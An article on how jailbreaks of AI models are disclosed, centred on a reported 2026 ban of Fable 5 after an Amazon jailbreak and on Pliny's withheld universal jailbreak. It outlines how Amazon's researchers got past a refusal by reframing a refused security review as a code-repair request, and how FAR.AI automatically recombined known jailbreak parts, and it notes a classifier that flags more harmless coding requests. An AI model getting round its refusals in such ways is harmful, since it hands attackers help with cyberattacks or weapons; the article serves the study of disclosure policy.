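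Google has argued that disclosure programmes are the wrong answer to jailbreaks because fixing jailbreaks takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, noting that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. A quick fix for one class can leave plenty of others, so a single disclosure deadline will suit some jailbreaks much better than others. Anthropic's draft severity scale allows it to raise a jailbreak's rating when no fix is likely soon, so the jailbreaks that most need secrecy may also need it for the longest time.

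Disclosure is also harder when a method works on several companies' models. CERT/CC published a notice about two jailbreaks that worked with almost the same wording on services including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and DeepSeek. Takahashi's method worked on 11 models from seven companies. Someone who finds a method like this has to notify every affected company, then decide whether to wait for the slowest before publishing.

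Some developers give jailbreakers few ways to report a method. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He got only an automated reply, whereas a jailbreaker who posts on X can expect somebody to notice.

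In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that submits reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC's process. Someone who finds a flaw could use it instead of contacting seven companies separately, but it can't make any of them respond.

### The jailbreak that got Fable 5 banned

Anthropic received the government's order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Fable 5. The order barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Willison (2026) ran a script that checked his access about once a minute, and he lost access to Fable 5 at 9:59 that evening.

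Pliny had announced his own jailbreak of Fable 5 two days earlier. His viral post may have made officials more nervous about the model, but there is no good evidence that it led to the ban. Both Anthropic and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #173*, traced the order to the separate jailbreak from Amazon, although 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines. We already had 11* (2026) called Pliny's post the "proximate cause".

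Amazon's researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but repaired it when they asked. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

Moussouris, who now runs Luta Security, read the report and told The Atlantic that this was "the model working as intended". She argued that defenders need to find, fix and test flaws every day, and that developers can't remove the model's ability to do this without making it worse at repairing code. Anthropic chose her as a reviewer by giving her the report, but she said the company wasn't paying her.

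Anthropic acknowledges that attackers can sometimes learn how to exploit a flaw by studying its fix, so a request to fix code isn't always harmless. But weaker models could find the same flaws, which makes this jailbreak a poor reason to withdraw Fable 5 in particular.

Part of Moussouris's prediction came true. To get the models back, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic admitted that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

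The government restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. A rumour of a second withdrawal on 2 July appears to be false. *Fable 6 The Return of the King*, Mowshowitz's account of the model's return, doesn't list one in its timeline, though he seems to have written it within days of the supposed event. Figures from the payments company Ramp, reproduced by Willison, are better evidence. Fable 5 accounted for 8% of Ramp customers' spending on Anthropic models in July, the third-largest share. These monthly figures don't fit an absence lasting most of the month, but they can't rule out a brief outage.

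The ban also led Anthropic to open a programme on HackerOne for reporting jailbreaks that get help with cyberattacks from Fable 5. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit a report without signing a secrecy agreement. Finders can publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and can report the same jailbreak to other developers. These terms are much closer to ordinary coordinated disclosure than the terms of the company's weapons bounty. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since the government had just shut down a model over a cyber jailbreak. That seems likely, although cyber findings may also be safer to publish than answers about chemical weapons.

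### A method nobody has confirmed

On 24 July 2026, Pliny announced that he had a universal jailbreak and would withhold it for a disclosure period to avoid causing more model bans. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 the same day. The timing may have been a coincidence, but it put his announcement in front of people already reading about a new model.

By early December, more than four months had passed, slightly longer than 0DIN had kept Takahashi's jailbreak private. No developer seems to have said publicly by then that Pliny had contacted it, no independent tester seems to have confirmed the method, and he doesn't appear to have published it. He may have reported it privately, possibly under terms that prevent both sides from discussing it.

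A method that worked on every leading model would have been a remarkable find. That summer the research group FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into parts, recombined them automatically, and ran several hundred thousand prompts. It found many universal jailbreaks in two of the four models it tested, but *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports none in the two strongest. Because FAR.AI worked from public techniques, Pliny could have found something its software couldn't. His record is a reason to take the claim seriously, but it is no substitute for testing the method.

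### Was he protecting the models or his reputation?

Pliny's stated reason fits his other views well. He has long argued that guardrails prevent little harm, so it would have been odd for him to withhold a jailbreak because criminals might use it. A ban takes the model away from everyone, which is nearly the opposite of what he means by liberation. He also had personal reasons to worry, because his reputation depends on having new models to break and at least one company had publicly blamed him for the loss of Fable 5.

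The announcement also protected Pliny's claim to priority. Galileo and Robert Hooke sometimes announced discoveries as scrambled letters so they could later prove they were first without telling rivals what they had found. A jailbreaker can do the same with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a text. Anyone with the text can check that it produces the same code, but nobody can practically recover a long prompt from the code. A hash posted on 24 July would prove that Pliny had the prompt by then, though not that it worked. It is unclear whether he posted one.

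By withholding the method, the jailbreaker kept his followers from trying it and from spreading his name by sharing the prompt. But withholding it also had advantages for someone who cares about his standing. Nobody could show that the jailbreak failed, and he could save it for a later model launch because developers couldn't train against a prompt they hadn't seen. He would mostly lose this second advantage if he gave the method to the developers, so it matters a lot whether he did.

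Keeping the method off X might not have prevented a ban. Amazon's researchers hadn't posted theirs as a public stunt, and it still led to the order against Fable 5. Afterward, Anthropic promised to notify the government when it learns of a significant jailbreak. A private report to Anthropic could therefore alert officials to a serious method sooner than a post that they might overlook. Pliny could avoid that risk by telling nobody, but then the developers couldn't fix the flaw before somebody else found it.
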